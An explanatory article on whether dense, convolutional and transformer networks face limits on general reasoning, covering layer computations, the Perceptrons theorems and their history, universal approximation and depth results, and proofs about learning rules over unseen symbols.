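# Do dense, convolutional and transformer networks each have a ceiling on general reasoning?

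## The three kinds of network and the claim about their limits

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs are close to correct. The three kinds that matter most here differ in how their parts connect. In a dense network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network (CNN) slides one small filter across an image or a sequence. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each position in the input receives information from the other positions.

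Dense networks became known for handling small inputs of a fixed size, CNNs for images, and transformers for language. One could conclude that each family reasons only within its own domain, however large its networks grow. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a similar view of language models. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he compared them to chess engines. Each new version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the last, but a chess engine would still be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

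François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* makes a broader claim that covers all three kinds of network. It describes every deep network as a curve fitted to data and reliable only near the examples it was trained on. By contrast, a July 2026 article in the online magazine Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that making language models bigger will soon stop producing worthwhile gains, although several leading researchers expect this to happen.

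### Layers, weights and training

A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input list has 3,072 entries, because each of the 1,024 pixels has a red, green and blue value. For text, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. A layer's weights are numbers that set how strongly each input affects each output. A deep network is a stack of such layers.

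Training usually starts from random weights. The software runs the network on a batch of examples, expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and works out by calculus how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Repeating this update with each new batch is called gradient descent. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They used a refined version of gradient descent to train their base models for 100,000 steps, which took about 12 hours. Dense and convolutional networks learn by the same procedure, so if the data and training recipe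 are the same, a difference between families has to come from what their layers compute.

### What each layer computes

A dense layer has the simplest formula:

y = φ(Wx + b)

The input list is x, W is a table with one row of weights for each output unit, and b is a list of offsets. The function φ acts on each entry separately, often by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without φ, a stack of dense layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because composing linear maps gives another linear map. Any output can depend on the whole input in a single step, but Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that what the layer learns about one location does not carry over to another.

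Their example is a network that predicts the centre of mass of a solar system from a list of its planets. The order of the list doesn't affect the answer, but an MLP that has learned the answer for one order may not give it for another. Ten planets can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and in the worst case the network has to treat each as a separate problem.

A convolutional layer does reuse what it learns:

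y(p) = φ( Σ F(d) x(p + d) + b )

Here p is a position in the image and d runs over the offsets in a small window, nine of them for a 3 by 3 filter. F(d) is the table of weights for one offset, and it does not depend on p. An edge detector learned on the left of the image therefore also works on the right. However, the output at p depends only on the inputs in the window around p. In an image 32 pixels wide, a network needs sixteen 3 by 3 layers before any unit depends on pixels at both the left and right edges. Most CNNs need fewer because they shrink the image along the way.

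Self-attention keeps the reuse and drops the restriction to neighbours. One unit of it, a head, multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned tables of weights, which gives a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It then computes:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √m

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, l), summed over all positions l

z(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j), summed over all positions j

The score s(i, j) is high when the query at i and the key at j point the same way. The middle line turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output z(i) is an average of the values, weighted by those shares. Here m is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by the square root of m because the dot product of two random vectors with entries of variance 1 has variance m, and they suspected that very large scores would make the gradients used in training almost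 zero. In models that generate text, each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions.

In a dense or convolutional layer, the strength of every connection is fixed once training ends. In self-attention, only the tables are fixed, and the strengths a(i, j) are computed anew for each input. One layer can compare any two positions directly, using the same procedure for every pair. An unmasked head ignores order, so shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a vector that encodes position to each token at the start.

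### Counting the weights

For the small colour image, these choices greatly change the number of weights. Leaving aside the offsets b, a dense layer from the image to an output of equal size needs one weight for every pair of input and output entries, or 3,072 × 3,072, about 9.4 million. A 3 by 3 convolution that turns the three colour channels into 64 channels of learned features needs only 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728. The convolution also produces a larger output, 65,536 numbers, and a dense layer with that much output would need about 201 million weights.

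A self-attention layer of width 64, meaning 64 numbers per position, has four 64 × 64 tables of weights: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that mixes the heads' outputs. That is 16,384 weights at any input length. (A small extra table first expands each pixel from 3 numbers to 64.) But the layer takes a lot of computation, because with every pixel as a position, each head computes 1,024 × 1,024 scores, about a million, every time it runs. Doubling the side of the image changes the counts as follows.

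| Layer | Weights, 32 × 32 image | Weights, 64 × 64 image | Scores per head, 32 × 32 | Scores per head, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, output as large as input | 9,437,184 | 150,994,944 | none | none |
| 3 × 3 convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 1,728 | 1,728 | none | none |
| Self-attention, width 64 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 16,777,216 |

The number of weights in the dense layer and the number of scores in the attention layer both grow sixteenfold. Training has to set the extra weights using the available examples, while the extra scores add computation on each input but nothing more to learn.

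### Families that share parts

The three kinds of network overlap. Every layer of the original transformer contains a small dense network, which it applies to each position separately with the same weights. In the base model, this dense network widens each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrows it again. It has about 2.1 million weights and the self-attention beside it has about 1 million, so the dense network holds about two thirds of the combined total. Vaswani and colleagues note that it can also be described as two convolutions with a filter of size 1.

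Transformers were also applied to images. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), researchers considered CNNs indispensable to vision when a team at Google tried doing without them. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the team (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a nearly standard transformer, as though the patches were words. Using patches also reduces the number of scores. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the 32 by 32 image has 64 positions, so each head forms 4,096 scores instead of about a million. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) gave a plain transformer individual pixels instead of patches. It classified and generated images well, but the method takes too much computation to be practical for most purposes.

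Many current language models mix layer types. Sebastian Raschka's curated *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes an October 2026 model from Liquid AI with 13 short convolutional layers and 11 attention layers. Other designs combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. Among the 138 entries that Raschka tallies in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 23 pair attention with linear-attention or similar recurrent layers, and 9 use another recurrent type, such as Mamba. Only one entry has no self-attention. A theorem about pure self-attention may therefore not apply directly to a model that people call a transformer.

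### Bias, novelty and scale

Transformers can handle images too, but convolution is usually credited with adding an inductive bias, which is anything apart from the data that makes a network more likely to learn some solutions than others. A convolutional layer is biased towards local patterns that mean the same thing everywhere in the image. A dense layer has almost no such bias. A vision transformer has little, and has to learn from scratch which patches are next to each other.

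Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how that affects accuracy. After training on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, their model scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, it approached or beat the best CNNs. So for recognising photographs, the convolution's bias mostly reduced the amount of training data needed. This is evidence about one perceptual task, and Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias that does not match the problem can rule out good solutions.

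The photographs in such tests resemble those used in training. Out-of-distribution generalisation, which means answering correctly on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples, is harder. Chollet gives the example of an ImageNet model that had no sofas to learn from and labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. A model can score highly on an ordinary test and still fail in this way, and most arguments about reasoning depend on such failures.

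A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training computation. Engineers use these curves to compare designs before paying for a large model. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, whose curves suggest that one change to the transformer cuts the training computation needed to reach the same error by roughly 7 to 18%. This error is usually an average over text similar to the training text, so a smooth curve doesn't show whether a larger model will manage a particular task that smaller ones fail. *Deep Learning with Python* goes further, arguing that the benchmarks cited to show the benefits of scale mainly reward memorised answers.

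### What counts as general reasoning

Here, "general reasoning" means the abilities that the tests in this dispute measure, since some other meanings of the term can't be tested by experiment. In some tests, a network must apply an abstract relation to new objects. For example, it learns to tell whether two shapes are the same, then has to do so for shapes that weren't in its training data. In others, it must combine familiar steps in new ways, as a person does when they use single-digit addition and carrying to add numbers of any length. Battaglia and colleagues call this ability combinatorial generalisation and regard it as a mark of human intelligence.

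The remaining tests require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from little evidence. Chollet calls this ability extreme generalisation, and the textbook includes a puzzle that, according to the text, no leading language model could solve. That part of the case quickly became outdated. Raschka reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation, compared with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

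This definition is based on performance, and Chollet would object to it. According to the textbook, a language model that answers correctly may only have retrieved and rerun a small program it stored during training. New objects and unfamiliar rules are meant to make such retrieval useless. How well this works depends on the test and on what the training data contained.

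## What a ceiling could mean

When a network fails a reasoning test, the score doesn't show why. Consider parity, the task of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If a network gets this wrong on lists of 400 digits, there may be no setting of its weights that gives the right answers. Some setting may work for 400 digits, while no single network works for lists of every length. Suitable weights may exist, but training may never find them, or may find them only after an impractical amount of training. The network may also fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write down a running count. People call all of these limits ceilings, but different evidence is relevant to each.

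| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No weights compute the function at a given input size | A proof that covers every setting of the weights | One setting that works |
| No fixed network computes it as inputs grow | A proof that the size, depth or precision needed keeps rising with the length | One network, with a proof that it is correct at every length |
| Training does not find the weights | A proof about a stated training method and source of data (failed runs are weaker evidence) | A successful run under the same conditions |
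| The cost is prohibitive | A lower bound on the cost that exceeds a stated budget | A method that fits the budget |
| The bare network fails but succeeds with written steps or tools | A proof that it fails alone, and a demonstration that it succeeds with help | Success without help, or failure with it |

Even if a thousand training runs fail, suitable weights may still exist. A network that answers correctly on inputs up to length 1,000 may still fail on longer ones. A dense layer accepts only a fixed number of inputs, so a longer list requires a new network. For dense networks, the question is therefore how fast the network's size has to increase as the list gets longer. Convolutional networks and transformers can apply the same weights to longer inputs, and theorists have proved limits on what transformers with a fixed number of layers can do as inputs grow.

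A claim about learning has to specify the training data. For example, one theorem about dense networks concerns symbols that never appear in training. A claim that a network needs a lot of training can easily be mistaken for a claim that it can't learn the task at all. *Transformer* contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a learner driver needs in Florida with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. The difference is large, but Waymo's system did learn to drive.

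The field's most famous ceiling shows how people confuse these claims. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved several limits on machines modelled on those of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Many people took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In the popular version of the story, the fatal flaw was that the machines could not compute a two-input function called exclusive-or.

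### Exclusive-or in four inequalities

Exclusive-or is parity for a list of two digits: the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, its two weights and its threshold θ would have to satisfy one inequality for each possible input:

(0, 0) → 0: 0 ≤ θ

(1, 0) → 1: w₁ > θ

(0, 1) → 1: w₂ > θ

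(1, 1) → 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no amount of training can make a single unit perform this task.

Two hidden units, placed between the inputs and the output, are enough to solve it:

h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5

h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

y = 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5

The unit h₁ outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ outputs 1 when two are. The network outputs 1 only when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. The same design works for n inputs with n hidden units, where unit k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1, and the output weights are +1, −1, +1 and so on. The weighted sum is then 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even, so a dense network with 400 hidden units can compute the parity of 400 digits.

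All of this was known before 1969. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for a doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). The thesis cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general way to train them.

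### What *Perceptrons* proved

The machines in the book were more capable than a single threshold unit. A perceptron, as Minsky and Papert define it, first computes a set of yes-or-no features of an image made of black and white points, which they call the retina. It then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the features. If one of the features is "both points are black", the machine can compute exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

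If a perceptron's features were unrestricted, one feature could compute the answer by itself, and there would be no limit to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron can do if each feature depends on only part of the image. They considered confining each feature to a small circle, or limiting how many points it can depend on, wherever those points lie. The perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any of its features depends on. They started with the circles, but according to their paper on the same work, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, they soon found order more interesting.

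Some tasks need only a low order. A figure is not convex exactly when a white point lies on a straight line between two black points, so features of three points are enough to test for convexity. Papert (1988) said in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

Parity is the worst case, because computing it requires at least one feature that depends on every point of the retina. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) goes through the proof. Parity depends only on the number of black points, not on where they are, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points leaves the answers unchanged. After averaging, the weighted sum is a polynomial in t, the number of black points, and its degree is no higher than the perceptron's order. The sum has to be above the threshold for odd t and not above it for even t, so it crosses the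 threshold at every step as t runs from 0 to the size of the retina. A polynomial with that many crossings must have a degree at least equal to the size of the retina.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson admired this approach, and in *Marvin Minsky* he describes how the book's proofs turn questions about computation into questions about low-degree polynomials. The theorem applied directly to Rosenblatt's Mark I, which had a retina of 20 by 20 points and features with at most 40 connections each. Computing parity on that retina requires a feature connected to all 400 points.

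The other famous result concerns connectedness, which means deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece. For features confined to small circles, Minsky and Papert use four long figures. The original figure is disconnected. Changing only its left end connects it, as does changing only its right end, but making both changes disconnects it again. No feature is wide enough to cover both ends. Let S be the original weighted sum minus the threshold, and let a and b be the amounts that the two changes add. A correct perceptron would need:

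S ≤ 0, S + a > 0, S + b > 0, S + a + b ≤ 0

These are the inequalities for exclusive-or with −S in place of θ, so no such perceptron exists. The book extends the result to perceptrons of limited order. Liu presents a proof that the required order grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of points. Minsky and Papert report that on a retina of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, some features would have to depend on many hundreds of points.

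These theorems mainly show how the required features grow with the image, for one trained layer on top of restricted features. Lipton (2016), in *Minsky the Theorist*, suggests that readers misunderstood the book because it was over a decade ahead of its time. The book contained the first strong lower bounds, or proofs of the minimum resources needed, for a large class of Boolean circuits. The bounds on order do not restrict an ordinary dense network, in which every hidden unit receives every input. Minsky and Papert knew of such networks and called them Gamba perceptrons.

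Rosenblatt's group had a convergence theorem, which guarantees that training a single layer will eventually find suitable weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert replied that trying every possible setting would eventually find them too, so the important question was how long training takes. Liu derives a lower bound for parity when each feature tests whether all the points in some set are black. Starting from zero weights, the standard training rule needs at least 2ⁿ/n steps for n points, or about 52,000 steps for 20 points and 27 billion for 40. The weights also grow exponentially.

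### Multilayer networks and the lost funding

Minsky and Papert offer an opinion about networks with several trained layers, but no general theorem. Near the end of the book, they mention "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and call confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In the preceding passage, which Liu reprints, they grant that one could build a universal computer entirely from threshold units. They add that a loop-free network can compute only functions of limited order if every layer has an order restriction. This is correct for a fixed number of layers. If each unit has 40 connections, two layers of features can reach at most 1,600 points, so a larger retina needs more layers.

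In an undated online comment, someone posting under the name of Minsky correctly notes that later training methods refuted none of the theorems, since these concern whether suitable weights exist at all. The commenter also guesses, without proof, that a loop-free network can't recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points.

For 10,000 points, a network needs about 30 layers instead of 10,000. It can first work out which pairs of black points are neighbours, then which pairs have a path of at most two steps between them, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers of threshold units, and 14 doublings are enough. Each doubling would need roughly a trillion units, which is impractical, but that number grows roughly as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

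Multilayer networks were held back in the 1960s by the difficulty of training them. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 Widrow had moved on to adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same problem and was running out of money. It switched to robotics and symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules.

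Back-propagation, which became widely known in 1986, removed this obstacle by computing gradients for the hidden layers too. Papert was unimpressed by an early demonstration in which a small network took 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or from its four possible inputs. The network had learned the function, so by then the complaint was about how much training it needed.

The dates also count against the idea that the book caused the fall in funding. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out. Denicoff's office offered grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military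 budget then required research to have direct military relevance. At a memorial for Rosenblatt in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

The book still did some damage. Many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Olazaran thinks they contributed to the crisis before the book was published. Minsky boasted in 1981 that it had put a stop to a stream of several thousand papers. Papert admitted that part of the motive was to stop money and effort going into what they saw as misguided applications. Most of this testimony comes from participants recalling events many years later, often with a side to defend. But the departures of 1965 and 1966 are fairly well established. A book published in 1969 can't have started them, though it probably made it harder for anyone to come back.

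In the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) asks what Minsky and Papert understood was missing from neural networks, and may still be missing. Bottou thinks whether the book killed neural network research is the wrong question.

### Universal approximation

A dense network with one hidden layer can compute any function of a list of zeros and ones. A simple construction uses one hidden unit for each input pattern whose answer is 1. That unit has a weight of +1 wherever its pattern has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0. Its threshold is 0.5 below the number of ones in the pattern, so only an exact match turns it on. The output unit turns on if any hidden unit is on, which makes the network a lookup table.

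In 1989, George Cybenko proved a similar result for inputs that vary continuously. Take any continuous function g of n numbers between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a number N of hidden units, and a choice of weights, such that for every input x:

| Σ cⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) − g(x) | < ε, summed over j = 1 to N

Here σ is a continuous S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In the same year, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a version that also allows σ to jump, as a threshold does. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that σ can be almost any function that is not a polynomial, including the common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero.

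Similar theorems hold for convolutional networks and transformers. Ding-Xuan Zhou proved in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that a stack of convolutions with short filters, followed by a weighted sum, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough layers. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2020), for sequences of fixed length and with the error averaged over inputs. Each layer needs only two attention heads and a dense part four units wide, provided there are enough layers and the network receives information about position.

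The theorems put no useful limit on the size of the network. For the parity of n digits, half of the 2ⁿ patterns have the answer 1, so the lookup table needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units. For 20 digits that is 524,288 units, while the counting network described earlier needs 20. In the construction by Yun and colleagues, the number of layers grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The theorems also don't cover learning. They guarantee that good weights exist, but training uses only some of the inputs, and many networks that give the same answers on those inputs give different answers on others. For example, a lookup table built only from the training examples would match all of them but output 0 for every new input.

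The third omission is the network's behavior outside the region the theorem covers. A network with one input and a hidden layer that replaces negative numbers with zero has an output made of straight pieces. It can approximate x² between 0 and 1 as closely as desired, but beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line while x² keeps curving. Similarly, a guarantee for sequences of 20 tokens doesn't extend to sequences of 21.

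### What depth saves

Size depends heavily on how the network arranges its units. Take a function T that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Two hidden units compute it:

T(x) = 2r(x) − 4r(x − ½), where r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

Feeding the output back into T gives a graph with two peaks, and every further application doubles the number of peaks. After 20 applications the graph has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, straight pieces. A network with 20 hidden layers of two units each can reproduce it exactly, using 40 units. With one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same graph needs more than a million units.

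Matus Telgarsky built on this idea in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) and showed that the gap remains even when the shallower network only has to approximate the function. For every whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that every network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units gets wrong by an average of at least 1/64. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network of 20 layers or fewer has at least that average error even with a million units.

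Telgarsky's theorem shows that shallow networks can be universal and still be useless for a particular function because they would need too many units. However, Telgarsky chose the function because shallow networks approximate it poorly, and the theorem does not show that training would find the deep solution.

### What remains of the claim

At a fixed input size, then, none of the three families has a representational ceiling, although each particular network does. For example, weights that take up 1,000 bits of storage have at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, too few to represent all 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs. But whenever a network can't compute a function, a larger one in the same family can. A claim that a whole family has a ceiling must therefore be about growth, learning, computing resources or the system around the network.

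According to Transformer, some sceptics blame the structure of language models and others blame the way companies train them. Yuan Cao, the head of the start-up Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that still has small holes however densely one weaves it. If the comparison is about what a network can represent on a bounded set of inputs, it conflicts with universal approximation, which allows the holes to be as small as one likes. Cao's stated worry is that models whose weights are fixed after training can't invent truly new concepts. The approximation theorems don't contradict this, since it would have to be a claim about inputs unlike the training data or about systems that don't keep learning.

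The surrounding system can matter as much as the network. Minsky and Papert compared perceptrons with machines that work one step at a time, and found that a small serial program can easily check whether a figure is connected. In Liu's account, a simple robot that moves around the image can do this while remembering only two locations, which takes about 27 bits of memory for an image of 100 by 100 points.

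Parity needs even less. The exclusive-or network above has two inputs, but it can handle a longer list if we give it the first two digits, then give it its own answer together with the third digit, and continue to the end. Three threshold units with fixed weights can therefore compute the parity of a list of any length, although they accept only two digits in a single pass. A language model that writes out intermediate steps works similarly, but it has to choose the steps itself. If it calls a calculator instead, part of the reasoning happens in a separate program. A test result therefore means little unless the testers report whether they allowed intermediate steps, outside tools or both.

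## Dense networks and symbols they have never seen

People can apply rules to things they have never encountered. An English speaker who learns the made-up verb "blicket", for example, can immediately say "blicketing". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks then used in psychology to model the mind couldn't learn to generalise this way. He granted that the networks could represent such rules, and contrasted this with Minsky and Papert's proof that single-layer perceptrons can't represent exclusive-or.

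### Marcus and the identity function

Marcus's main example was the identity function, which outputs a copy of its input. A dense network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs learned to copy lists of ten binary digits when it trained on all 1,024 of them. Marcus then trained the network only on lists ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary. When the test list was all ones, the network copied every digit except the last, which it turned into a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference. People who saw a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

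The network's answer is consistent with its training data, in which the last digit was always 0. Marcus said the answer differed from the human one, but he did not call it wrong. It matters whether a test item lies inside what Marcus calls the training space, the set of inputs whose every feature value occurred somewhere in training. Networks can often handle new items inside this space, such as an even number they haven't seen. Every odd number lies outside it, because the last digit was never 1 in training.

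The failure follows from how gradient descent changes the weights. The gradient for a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's value, so if the last input is 0 in every example, its weights keep their random starting values. The weights entering an output unit change according to that unit's own error, so the last output learns to produce 0 whatever the other nine learn. The outputs influence one another through the hidden layer, but each still has to learn separately how to use that layer.

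More examples of the same kind don't help. Marcus argued that a network trained on "a rose is a rose" and 998 similar sentences would still fail on the thousandth word. In a small experiment, a recurrent network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Experience with a different rule didn't help either. One network learned to copy all ten digits of a list, including the last, and then to reverse lists ending in 0. It still could not reverse lists ending in 1.

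In a later chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003), Marcus said the claim depends on how the network encodes its input. If one input unit holds a whole number and connects to one output unit with a weight of 1, the network copies any number. Training can find that weight from very few examples. The problem arises when one variable is spread over many units, such as one for each digit or word, because a rule learned on some units does not transfer to the rest. Marcus therefore rejected the simple claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules.

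### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) turned part of this criticism into a theorem. It defines a family of problems called template tasks. A template is a string containing wildcards, written as Greek letters. Replacing the wildcards with symbols produces an example. Each wildcard gets the same symbol everywhere it appears, different wildcards get different symbols, and none of these symbols may already appear in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, where both wildcards have become Q, or QQSST, where β has become S, which is already in the template.

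Each template has a label. The network receives only the finished strings and their labels, and it passes if it also correctly labels strings of unseen symbols. In one task, two short programs both set α to 1 and β to −1, but one prints α and the other prints β. The network has to predict the printed value when the variables have new names. Some word problems and intelligence-test puzzles fit the same format.

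The smallest interesting task has two templates, αα for "same" and αβ for "different". Suppose the training data consists of AA and BB, labelled +1, and AB and BA, labelled −1, and the test strings are CC and CD.

### Why the dense network must fail

Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the dense network one input for each symbol in each position, a scheme known as one-hot encoding. With four symbols and two positions, there are eight inputs:

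| String | First position: A B C D | Second position: A B C D | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA (training) | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | +1 |
| BB (training) | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | +1 |
| AB (training) | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | −1 |
| BA (training) | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | −1 |
| CC (test) | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 | +1 |
| CD (test) | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | −1 |

Swapping the last two columns of digits exchanges C and D in the second position only. This turns CC into CD but leaves all four training strings unchanged, because both columns contain only zeros in those strings.

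Exchanging the weights that leave those two inputs also gives an equally likely starting point, because the starting weights are independent random draws from the same bell curve. Training makes the same changes to the rest of the network from both starting points. The weights leaving the two unused inputs receive no gradient, so they stay exchanged. Every possible training run therefore has an equally likely twin, in which the network answers CD as the first network answers CC.

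Over many runs, then, the answers to CC and CD have the same distribution. If the network answers "same" to CC in 70% of runs, it also answers "same" to CD in 70% of runs. It is right 70% of the time on one string and 30% on the other, an average of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for the size of the error. If a is the average output for both strings, then on at least one of them the expected squared error is no smaller than

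max( (a − 1)², (a + 1)² ) ≥ 1

A network that always outputs 0 would do equally well. The theorem is about averages over runs, so a single run can still get both strings right by luck.

The argument holds for any number of training examples, layers and training steps, and for the common variants of gradient descent. Adding a million other symbols to the data would change nothing as long as C and D stayed out of it. The general theorem covers every task whose templates consist entirely of wildcards and do not all have the same label, provided there are enough unseen symbols to fill a string.

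Suitable weights do exist, since a network could have one hidden unit for each symbol, including C and D, that turns on when both positions contain that symbol. The theorem therefore proves a limit on learning for a stated training method and encoding. Marcus had already noticed that weights from unused inputs do not learn. The symmetry argument goes further by showing that the error can't fall below a fixed level.

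### Why a transformer can succeed

A transformer looks up each symbol's vector, or embedding, in a single table shared by every position, so C and D can't be swapped in the second position alone. Swapping them in the table turns CC into DD and CD into DC. The correct labels stay the same, so the symmetry no longer forces an error.

That removes the obstacle, but the network still has to detect the relation. Self-attention helps because it compares the vectors at different positions. If we write 1 where two positions hold the same symbol and 0 where they don't, the strings give these tables:

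CC: (1, 1), (1, 1)

CD: (1, 0), (0, 1)

The table for CC is the same as for AA, and the table for CD is the same as for AB. Attention scores carry information about these matches, and a later layer can use it even if it has no information about which symbols are involved.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this is enough for a simplified transformer. It has one attention layer and one dense layer, both extremely wide, and training adjusts only the final output weights, leaving the rest random. Such a model in effect labels a new string by its similarity to the training strings. For a dense network of this kind with one-hot inputs, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC and CD share no symbols with the training strings, so they are equally dissimilar to all of them. In the transformer, similarity also depends on the pattern of matches within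 each string, so CC has much the same similarity to most of the training strings as other "same" strings do.

For n training examples, the theorem bounds the error on any string x that matches a template with correct label y:

| f(x) − y | ≤ C √( log(1/δ) / n ) + C √( 1/ρ )

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), where δ is a small, chosen failure probability. The constants c and C depend on the task and the model's settings, but not on n or ρ. The first error term comes from noise in the labels and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on ρ, the diversity of the symbols, which is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all templates and symbols, that a given symbol fills one of a template's wildcards. If pairs of different symbols are drawn uniformly at random from an alphabet of m symbols, each symbol appears in a pair with probability 2/m, so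 ρ = m/2.

Halving the first term takes four times as many examples, and halving the second takes four times as many symbols. With only A and B in the training data, ρ is 1, and the second term stays at C no matter how often the four strings repeat. The theorem guarantees success on unseen symbols only after training on enough examples with enough different symbols, so it doesn't guarantee that a transformer will solve the tiny task in the table.

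Ordinary two-layer transformers handled new variable names better as the training set grew. But they did well on the two-program task only after training on what Boix-Adserà and colleagues considered a very large number of examples for such a simple problem. The researchers reduced the number needed by giving each attention head one extra trainable number. The head multiplies the dot product of the vectors at two positions by this number and adds the result to its usual score. It can then detect matching symbols by adjusting one number instead of a whole table of weights. On several template tasks, this change cut the amount of data needed about tenfold.

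Their proof uses squared error, for which the trained model has an exact formula. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) extends the guarantee to classification with a logistic loss, which is more common for that task. The model still only has to sort strings into known categories.

### Copying an unseen symbol

Transformers have more trouble when the answer is an unseen symbol. The simplest such task has the template α with the label α. After training on A → A, B → B and C → C, the model should answer D with D. This is Marcus's identity function with symbols in place of digits.

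Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse a model with an attention layer and no dense layer. They prove that as its embeddings get wider, the drop in the loss on D at the start of training shrinks towards zero, even though the loss on the training symbols still falls. Large transformers fail to copy in this sense. The theorem covers only the start of training, but copying also got worse with wider embeddings in their experiments.

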